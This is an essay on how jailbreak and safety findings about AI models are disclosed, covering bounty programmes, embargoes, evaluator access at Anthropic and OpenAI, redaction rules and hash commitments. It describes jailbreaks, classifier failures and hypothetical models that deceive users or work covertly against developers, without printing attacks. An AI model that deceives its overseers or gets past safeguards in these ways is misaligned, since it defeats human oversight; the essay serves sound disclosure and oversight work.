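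An offer to share prompts on request is weaker still, because the authors decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. A critic who suspects them of exaggerating has to ask them for the evidence. *PAST2HARM*'s data-use agreement at least makes the terms of access more formal, although the paper does not say who does the vetting.

The AAIMES Network also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer of the system they test. An evaluator who depends on the developer may gain from making the system look safe. Authors who sell safety services should disclose that too, since they may gain from making a model look unsafe.

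Schneier has the stronger argument about the poems. The researchers themselves said almost anybody could write them, so keeping them secret gave the public little protection and prevented outsiders from checking the result. But if a jailbreak took an expert many hours to find and produced accurate weapons information, the researchers should leave the prompt out of the paper and name somebody outside their team who has seen it work.

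## The case for telling developers first and the public later

Supporters of coordinated disclosure accept that a working attack can be too dangerous to publish right away, but they expect it to become public within weeks or months, once the developer has had time to fix it. In late 2023, for example, researchers got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to reveal names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. They worked with OpenAI to get the problem fixed before announcing it, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025).

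### How disclosure works in computer security

A tester first sends the company that makes the software a private report with the steps to reproduce the flaw. The company confirms the flaw and works on a fix during an embargo, while the tester keeps it secret. When the fix is ready or the embargo ends, the company, the tester or a coordinating body publishes an advisory to tell users what is wrong and how to protect themselves.

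Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks people who find flaws in the company's systems to describe how severe the flaws are, how to reproduce them, and any plans to publish. The company promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to fix confirmed flaws as far as is feasible.

Anthropic also uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with shorter ones for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish the most serious flaws after 30 days and the rest after 45, or as soon as a patch is out. A company that is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic plans to take the report to an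 outside coordinator and publish when the deadline passes.

Under this approach, publication would happen in two stages. On the five-level scale, the public would learn early that a weakness exists and get the mechanism and any working material later. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch is available before releasing the full technical details, so that people have time to install the patch.

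A coordinator is most useful when a flaw affects several companies or when one of them ignores the tester. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a number in a shared catalogue, so everyone can tell they are discussing the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that under this system no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

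### Where jailbreaks differ from software bugs

In one way, jailbreaks are easier to handle, because nobody needs an extra 30 days to install a patch for a hosted model.

It is harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. A company may block the exact prompt in the report while small variations still work, as Pliny the Liberator says often happens with his. Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks allows for some that exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Waiting for a fix before publishing is a poor rule by itself, because a company could declare a partial fix complete or say that it needs another year. Testers also need a deadline, and they should try variations of the attack before they agree that it no longer works.

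One attack may also work on many developers' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to each affected company, but a tester may not know which companies are affected without testing all their models. The companies will also finish their fixes at different times. Publishing when the first fix is ready leaves the other companies exposed, while waiting for the slowest company delays the news for every company's customers.

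Developers could help by sharing reports with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such information. They want the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

An embargo helps least with open-weight models. It can give companies that host these models time to add a classifier, and developers time to improve the next version, but an attack on a downloaded copy will be just as dangerous when the embargo ends. The same is true of a harmful output from any model, so a delay alone does not make either safe to publish.

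For the most dangerous jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose coordinated disclosure with some details withheld permanently. Testers could publicise their work "at a high level" after a fix or a reasonable delay, but full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential. Permanent secrecy seems right for weapons information, but it would be too strict for a harmless prompt that no longer works.

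### Reporting channels in 2026

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in its chatbot's answers, though Anthropic was about to test one, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. They also complained that the confidentiality agreements never expired and that the companies graded reports against unpublished standards.

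The table shows the routes at those two companies. The terms for Anthropic's weapons and cyber programmes come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and the rest come from the companies.

| Route | Who can use it | Reward | When the tester may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | A non-disclosure agreement applies, with no end date given |
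| Anthropic, weapons | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, other jailbreaks by email | Anyone | None stated | Unclear |

OpenAI's pages mostly support the criticism. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required confidentiality for "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, doubled the top reward and kept the non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI therefore already had a year-round programme for biology when Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for such programmes in August.

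The biology programme is also narrower than the "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" programme they describe. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty in March for other safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks. The company says it may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. Somebody with a chemical-weapons jailbreak therefore has no obvious place to report it.

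Barton-Cooper and Gleave are a little too harsh on Anthropic when they write that a tester who is rejected from a bounty programme, or will not sign its agreement, has nowhere to disclose a weapons jailbreak safely to developers. Anyone can email a jailbreak report under both Anthropic's 2025 policy and the bounty rules it posted in May 2026, though the two give different addresses. But both documents exclude jailbreaks from the main programme, so it is unclear whether someone who emails one can count on an acknowledgement within three days or on Anthropic's safe harbour, its promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Testers might reasonably hesitate to send evidence that they broke the company's usage rules.

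Testers can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can warn other companies about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the stricter terms for weapons jailbreaks to a lack of outside pressure. Weapons information also stays dangerous for a long time, which is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret. But that danger does not explain why a tester needs permission to say that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic took three weeks to fix it.

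In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asked researchers to test its weapons safeguards by attacking classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly. Early testing like this reduces the need for an embargo, because the company can fix a flaw before the public depends on the safeguard. It cannot replace reporting after release, when many more people will be trying to break the model.

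### Google's preference for in-product reports

Google pays up to $20,000 for security flaws in its AI products but leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company does not think a bounty is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks people to report these issues through the product, with details of the model and context. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote another reason, that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

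Telling the developer first makes sense for a single bad answer. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version of a model failed and how the user accessed it, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. A report sent from inside the product can include those details even if the user doesn't know them. It also takes seconds to send, so ordinary users may bother to do it.

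Feedback on individual answers works badly for reporting a universal jailbreak, which is a method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's "thumbs-down" button and got no acknowledgement and no way to follow what happened next. They also tried a form for reporting illegal content, where Google states that submitting a report does not guarantee any action. They dispute Google's claim that repairs must take a long time. Even if Google is right, a slow repair is a reason to have a channel where testers and engineers can stay in contact. It might be a reason not to offer a bounty, but Google could accept detailed reports without paying for them.

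Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI gives an email address for jailbreak reports, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from it.

### Who grades the reports

A company that rates the severity of the jailbreaks reported to it has reasons to rate them low. It may owe a reward for a serious one, and it may have advertised that its model withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a finding one developer treats as top severity might barely interest another. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, and even its staff find that companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

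The standards are partly disclosed. OpenAI told applicants that one prompt had to get answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. But a tester also needs to know how good an answer must be, and OpenAI reserves the right to decide on rewards for partial successes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish enough of their standards for an expert in the field to judge whether a report qualifies. They would also let testers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the decision in its published statistics.

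Publishing a standard for grading answers about biological weapons carries some risk, because an attacker could learn what to look for from a precise list of what counts as a dangerous answer. The companies could publish the general criteria and show the sensitive examples only to the independent expert.

### Transluce's 60-day limit

After telling a developer about a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, the evaluator Transluce will generally wait no longer than 60 days before publishing, unless the two agree on more time and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. Transluce reserves the term "security vulnerability" for reproducible flaws that people widely agree are undesirable, that could give malicious users meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and that have a specific, feasible fix. The term covers universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses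 in safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse.

Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws, such as a chatbot flattering its users, manipulating them or harming their mental health. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during an embargo, and whether keeping quiet would make the public safer. News that a chatbot flatters people helps attackers very little and may help customers choose a better one, so an embargo would mainly help the developer.

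This distinction is sensible, but it leaves a gap. Suppose a universal jailbreak gets weapons information from a model and nobody knows how to fix it. Read literally, Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability would exclude this jailbreak because it has no specific fix, so the 60-day limit would not apply. Transluce could still withhold the dangerous details as an information hazard. But the developer would be under less pressure to admit a problem it could not solve, even though customers and regulators would particularly want to know about it. A separate deadline for announcing that the jailbreak exists, whether or not there is a fix, would close the gap.

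Transluce may also skip the advance warning if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat testers decently. For a dangerous jailbreak, though, publishing the method without warning would harm the public as well as the company. Transluce would also need to use its information-hazard exception and publish only the finding.

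The policy is meant to satisfy AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce explains that under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Outsiders can then compare what an evaluator promised with what it did, and a developer knows the terms before testing begins. But two evaluators with published policies could still handle the same jailbreak differently, and a developer choosing between them might prefer the one with the longer embargo.

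### One report for many developers

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a tester who wanted to warn a dozen organisations about the same flaw could spend a day or more filling in forms. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, worked with more than 30 others and led a proposal to change this. According to MIT News, its main measures are a standard form for reporting AI flaws, reporting channels at the big AI companies, and a system for sharing flaws between developers.

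The proposal also called for a safe harbour. Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that companies' terms of service often forbid activities like reverse engineering, which can deter people from looking for serious flaws. Cohen and Sherrets work for HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for AI companies and could gain business from the plan, but their point about legal risk is still good, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave make it too.

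In July 2026, Longpre and several of the same collaborators released FLARE-AI, a free online tool that implements part of the proposal. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. These figures look more favourable than Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account because the survey included public databases and ordinary security programmes. For example, Anthropic's bounty is one of the nine that allowed public disclosure, but the company does not accept jailbreaks through it.

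People reporting a flaw through the FLARE-AI tool first state whether it has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material is illegal in many places, even as evidence, so the tool does not accept those reports and directs the reporters to the proper authorities. Everyone else fills in between six and 30 fields. The tool turns the answers into a standard report that other software can read and suggests who should receive it, but the reporter decides. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, which can coordinate with the affected companies.

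At its launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers had tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped the designers remove confusing questions. But Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and coordination for future research, so nobody yet knows whether it gets flaws fixed faster.

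Sending a working attack to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each of twelve recipients had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not keeping a central store of reports that hackers could steal. Testers can reduce it further by sending the exact prompts only to the developers who need them, and a general description to everybody else.

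Easy reporting could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. At a July forum held by the CVE Program, which catalogues software flaws, participants said the growing number of AI-assisted reports was adding work at every stage from checking to repair (CVE Program, 2026). A standard form should help developers sort jailbreak reports, but they will still have to test each one. If they fall behind, embargoes will expire before they have looked at the flaws.

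### Do embargoes protect developers more than the public?

An embargo lets a company stay silent for weeks while its customers keep using a product they might trust less if they knew about the flaw. If attackers already know about it, the embargo hides it only from the customers. In the first half of 2026, attacks on about 23% of exploited software flaws had begun on or before the day of disclosure, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none of them get exploited*.

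That is a good reason to end an embargo early when there are signs of an attack, as Anthropic plans to do with its seven-day target, but not to abandon embargoes. For the other 77% or so, the first confirmed attack came after disclosure, and the figures exclude the many flaws with no known exploitation. They also concern ordinary software, where attacks may be easier to detect than a private conversation with a jailbroken model.

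The objection is stronger against non-disclosure agreements with no end date. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A company that can enforce silence forever has much less reason to fix the problem quickly. It can also hide how often its safeguards fail, which protects its reputation long after the attack has stopped working.

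These agreements may reduce the number of private reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that many commenters on the forum Hacker News disliked OpenAI's terms, and one with relevant interests thought signing was "a lot to ask". A few comments cannot show how many skilled testers the terms deter. But any tester who is deterred might publish or sell the jailbreak instead, in which case the agreement would have made the public less safe.

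An embargo serves the public better if it ends on a date the company cannot extend alone, and if the tester can warn governments and other affected developers in the meantime. Anthropic insists on a deadline when it reports flaws to other companies. When outsiders report ordinary security flaws to Anthropic, it says it supports their right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no date for giving it. It could accept the same deadlines it expects others to meet.

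Deadlines work less well for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A company that misses the deadline for an ordinary bug can expect the tester to publish the details. If the jailbreak produces weapons information, a responsible tester will not publish the prompt, and the company knows it. The tester can still threaten to announce the failure and the delay without revealing the prompt, but only if the non-disclosure agreement allows it.

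## The case for full reports to vetted readers and summaries for the public

A tester can write two versions of a jailbreak report. The full version, with the prompts, the model's answers and the test records, goes to the developer, regulators, and researchers whose identity and purpose have been checked. The public version gives the findings and states what the tester removed and why.

The full report can stay restricted after an embargo would have ended, and vetted readers outside the tester's team can check the evidence. But somebody has to vet those readers, guard the file and decide what the public may see.

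The NSABB wanted the H5N1 papers released this way in 2011, but no system for doing so existed. Microsoft and IBBIS have since built one for a single paper on DNA screening. AI evaluators now have several partial systems, many of them less than a year old. In most of these, a company lets outsiders read its private information and then has a say in what they publish. With H5N1, the scientists held the details and the government's advisers wanted to restrict access to them. An AI company has more reasons for secrecy than a flu laboratory. It wants to keep attackers from misusing its model and competitors from copying its methods, and it may not want customers to know how often its safeguards fail.

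### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute's arrangement is the simplest. Davies describes how the institute finds attacks, reports them to the developer and helps fix them, as it did with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on a set of classifiers. The developer receives the attack, while the public mostly learns how hard it was to find. Jailbreaking one model took the institute about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

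These figures are useful even without the attacks. They help readers understand how a company can report strong safeguards while people on X post jailbreaks of the same model, since the company may have focused on biology and the posts may be about something else. But Davies did not say whose model took 30 minutes, which is what a business choosing between models would most like to know.

The institute also depends on the companies' consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing in September 2026. In *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister said on 3 December that the institute still tests the most capable models before release and has a strong relationship with Anthropic. Both accounts can be true if the refusal concerned a single model. But if a company can refuse testing,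 the institute is in a weak position to insist on publishing something the company dislikes.

### METR's access at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has read Anthropic's private documents on several occasions. In a 2025 pilot, METR saw an unredacted internal review and received answers to a checklist, but could not publish the answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* later drew on a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that were missing from the public version. METR (2026) reviewed both the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and the redactions Anthropic had made for the public. Reviewing redactions is a valuable job for a vetted reader, because people who have seen only the public version can't do it.

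In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could block their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some methodology after its feedback.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms for evaluators on 15 October. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but kept a right to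 require redactions that it described as narrow.

The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

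Anthropic redacted far more after giving up its veto than before. This isn't necessarily bad faith, because the October review was light and based on a single document, while the November team had seen extensive data about how the company does its research. A narrow reason for redacting can still cover most of the evidence when the subject of the report is itself a trade secret. It should cover much less of a jailbreak report, because competitors can learn little about how to train a better model from a prompt that gets past a classifier.

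The two versions of a report can also differ in emphasis. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private version. Vetted readers should therefore be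 free to criticise the summary as well as the redactions.

The House of Commons committee on business and science has since asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason for not publishing something is not automatically a good reason for withholding it from a committee that reads it in private. That is the main argument for having two versions, and White did not answer it in the letter. Anthropic could reply that a committee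 is more likely to leak than six people working in the company's own offices, but it would have to make that case.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that by September the company was asking for time to fix problems before outside assessors published them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

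*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff work on site at OpenAI and examine the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

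The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a poor rule for the public because it depends on which model a finding concerns, not on whether the finding is dangerous. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model often deceives its users, it could not publish that finding, even though doing so would help no attacker.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, has a more specific safeguard. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI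 refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency", meaning that evaluators may disclose the limits on what they can share.

The table compares the terms as the evaluators have described them.

| Evaluation | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
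| METR's review for Anthropic, October 2026 | Block the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had this power and redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or refuse the write-up | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions; results on internal-only models stay private | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
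| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

Critics think OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with a pledge by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Limited access also affects the public version, because evaluators can only summarise what they have seen. A report may have no redactions because the company did not show the evaluators anything confidential.

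### Sharing among developers

Rival developers may also need the full report. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In principle, a developer that receives a jailbreak can pass it on through the Forum without making it public.

Outsiders can't tell how well this works, but there is some reason for doubt. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies find it "very tough socially and legally" to share detailed information privately with competitors, and that people who have tried private sharing programmes found them very difficult. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, adds that developers learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each publishes.

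Jailbreaks may be easier to share than most safety evidence, since a prompt reveals little about how a company trains its models. But details of how a classifier failed may reveal a good deal about it, so a company might prefer to keep them private. The agreement also doesn't help developers outside the Forum or the people who use their models.

### Redaction rules in law

Governments have begun to regulate redaction, although their rules concern the safety documents that developers write about themselves and not jailbreak reports by outsiders.

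California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish reports on new models and a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they redact anything, they must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" to the extent that the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

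This is close to the public half of the two-version model, since readers learn that something is missing and roughly why. It is weaker on the other half, full reports for vetted readers, because the developer decides what to remove and the redaction rule doesn't require it to send the removed text to anybody. Keeping that text for five years mainly helps if an official later has a reason to demand it.

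The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It let developers make "appropriate redactions" to the safety protocol they published, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. But the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

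The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring both versions. Developers that sign the voluntary code give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework and to a report on each model that poses systemic risks. They publish "a summarised version" where this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, leaving out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal "sensitive commercial information". The AI Office can therefore compare the two versions. However, the code's rules for the public version are less strict than California's, because a summary doesn't have to show where the developer cut something.

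None of these rules would have led to the publication of METR's evidence, because they all allow redactions for commercial reasons. The European approach would be the most useful to a body like the Commons committee, because it distinguishes between what a company may withhold from the public and what it may withhold from officials.

### Proving that a withheld file has not changed

If a tester publishes a summary now and shows a regulator the full report next year, the regulator can't tell whether somebody has rewritten the report in between. A cryptographic commitment solves this problem cheaply. It works like a sealed envelope that a tester leaves in public view:

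1. The tester finishes the full report and generates a long random string.
2. The tester puts the string and the report through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. With the common function SHA-256, the code is 64 characters long.
3. The tester publishes the code beside the summary, and keeps the report and the random string private.
4. Later, the tester gives both to the regulator, who applies the same formula and checks that the code matches.

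The published code is *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where *m* is the report, *r* is the random string, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining one to the other. Changing even a comma in *m* will almost certainly produce a completely different code. To cheat, a tester would need two reports with the same code, and finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

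The random string stops people from guessing the contents. Suppose a tester has hidden only the name of the model, and there are ten candidates. Anybody could put all ten names through the formula and see which one matched if they didn't also have to guess the string.

A tester can also commit to each passage separately, then use the formula to combine the codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single code represents the whole report. Anyone given one passage, its random string and a few of the other codes (ten for a report of about a thousand passages) can confirm that the passage belongs to the original. This suits jailbreaks well because the tester could release the prompt after a fix while keeping the harmful answer secret, and the public could check that the prompt was the one in the original report.

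METR could have published such a code for its unredacted assessment. If Anthropic then gave the Commons committee a copy, the committee could confirm that it was the text METR wrote. California could ask developers to publish a code for each document they redact, so that an official who demanded the original four years later would know it was genuine.

A commitment doesn't show that the report is true, because a tester can commit to an invented transcript as easily as to a real one. A tester could also prepare several versions, publish a code for each, and later reveal only the most convenient one, so the summary should identify a single code as the one for the full report. A commitment makes vetted readers more useful but can't replace them, because it adds very little if nobody independent ever opens the file.

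### Who gets to read the full version

At present, developers mostly choose their own readers. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those are sensible things to check, but a company could also use that power to reject the people most likely to embarrass it.

Cotra objects that vetted access leaves everybody else relying on the evaluators' judgement. Outside scientists would be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than company staff from faster progress, so they might weigh the evidence differently. They also need to see the evidence to tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra is writing mainly about whether humans could lose control of AI, a question that has no settled methods and depends heavily on judgement. Whether a jailbreak works is a simpler question, and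 the public can more reasonably accept a vetted reader's answer to it, but how much the jailbreak would help somebody build a weapon is again a matter of judgement.

Cotra doesn't ask evaluators to publish everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. Cotra believes a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as the investigators. A public jailbreak report could aim for the same standard while leaving out the working attack. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) gives its prompts only in abstracted form but includes the scoring rules and names the models.

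Pseudonymous amateurs are harder to accommodate because they have no institution to vouch for them. IBBIS lets researchers apply for access to Microsoft's material under published conditions, which is fairer than waiting for an invitation. For jailbreaks, authors and companies mostly run their own schemes, and an independent tester who wants to deposit a dangerous finding with a neutral party has few options. Large developers have ways to admit a few evaluators, but the AI field, like the NSABB before it, still lacks a general service to hold full reports and decide who may read them.

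### Leaks

Each additional reader could leak the report or have it stolen. Attackers have already targeted METR. METR (2026) disclosed that somebody stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

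Keeping the material on the developer's premises reduces this risk. The evaluators at OpenAI work on site, and Transluce's staff use devices that the company provides. This works better for large datasets than for jailbreaks, because a reader can memorise a short prompt or copy it onto paper. For a short attack, the safest approach is to let most vetted readers see the records of the test and show the exact wording only to those who must repeat it.

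Sending the report to the developer first, and to researchers only after the fix, would also reduce the danger of a leaked prompt, but not of a leaked harmful answer.

### Secrecy that spreads

Organisations that can classify information tend to classify too much of it. An employee who releases a dangerous passage may be blamed for what follows, while one who blacks out a harmless passage will probably never be criticised for it. Over time, employees can start to routinely apply a rule meant for exceptional cases.

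Anthropic's record is too short to show such a trend, and the difference between October and November has an innocent explanation. But the terms do little to prevent such a trend. METR can disclose that Anthropic removed something, but nothing in METR's redaction summary commits Anthropic to restoring the text later. California's law doesn't require developers to publish redacted text once the reason for secrecy has passed. IBBIS, by contrast, can declassify material when the risk subsides.

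A simple remedy would be to put a review date on each redaction, after which the text becomes public unless somebody gives a fresh reason to withhold it. For a prompt, that date should come shortly after testers confirm that the developer has fixed the flaw. Trade secrets also lose value over time, and details of how a company trained a model in 2026 may be of little use to competitors a few years later. Redactions of instructions for making a weapon should not expire automatically.

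### Redaction to avoid embarrassment

A company can use a legitimate reason for redaction to hide something that merely makes it look bad, and one redacted incident at Anthropic shows why the public might worry about this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the incident, rated it important and concluded that the company could publish it in some form. An AI model's opinion is not strong evidence that the company acted improperly, and there may have been a good reason to remove the details. But redacting the whole incident is harder to justify than redacting only the dangerous parts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of such reports but had not done so.

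Apollo's rule against removing unfavourable findings helps, but a company will rarely admit that it removed something because it was embarrassing, and it can usually point to something confidential in the same passage. The right to disclose that redactions affected the conclusions is a better protection, because a company that removes too much will face headlines about it, as Anthropic did in November. Even then, readers learn only that evidence is missing and can't judge whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

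Someone who has read the removed text and has no stake in the outcome would have to judge that. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the board of OpenAI's foundation. A regulator with the unredacted report, as the European code provides, would be more independent of the company and could ask it to restore a passage or at least explain the redaction more fully.

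## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the scoring of jailbreak severity

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after receiving a jailbreak report that almost nobody outside the companies and agencies involved had read. Anthropic took both models offline. Its customers knew that somebody had found a jailbreak but had only conflicting accounts of how serious it was. Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could discuss it in the same terms.

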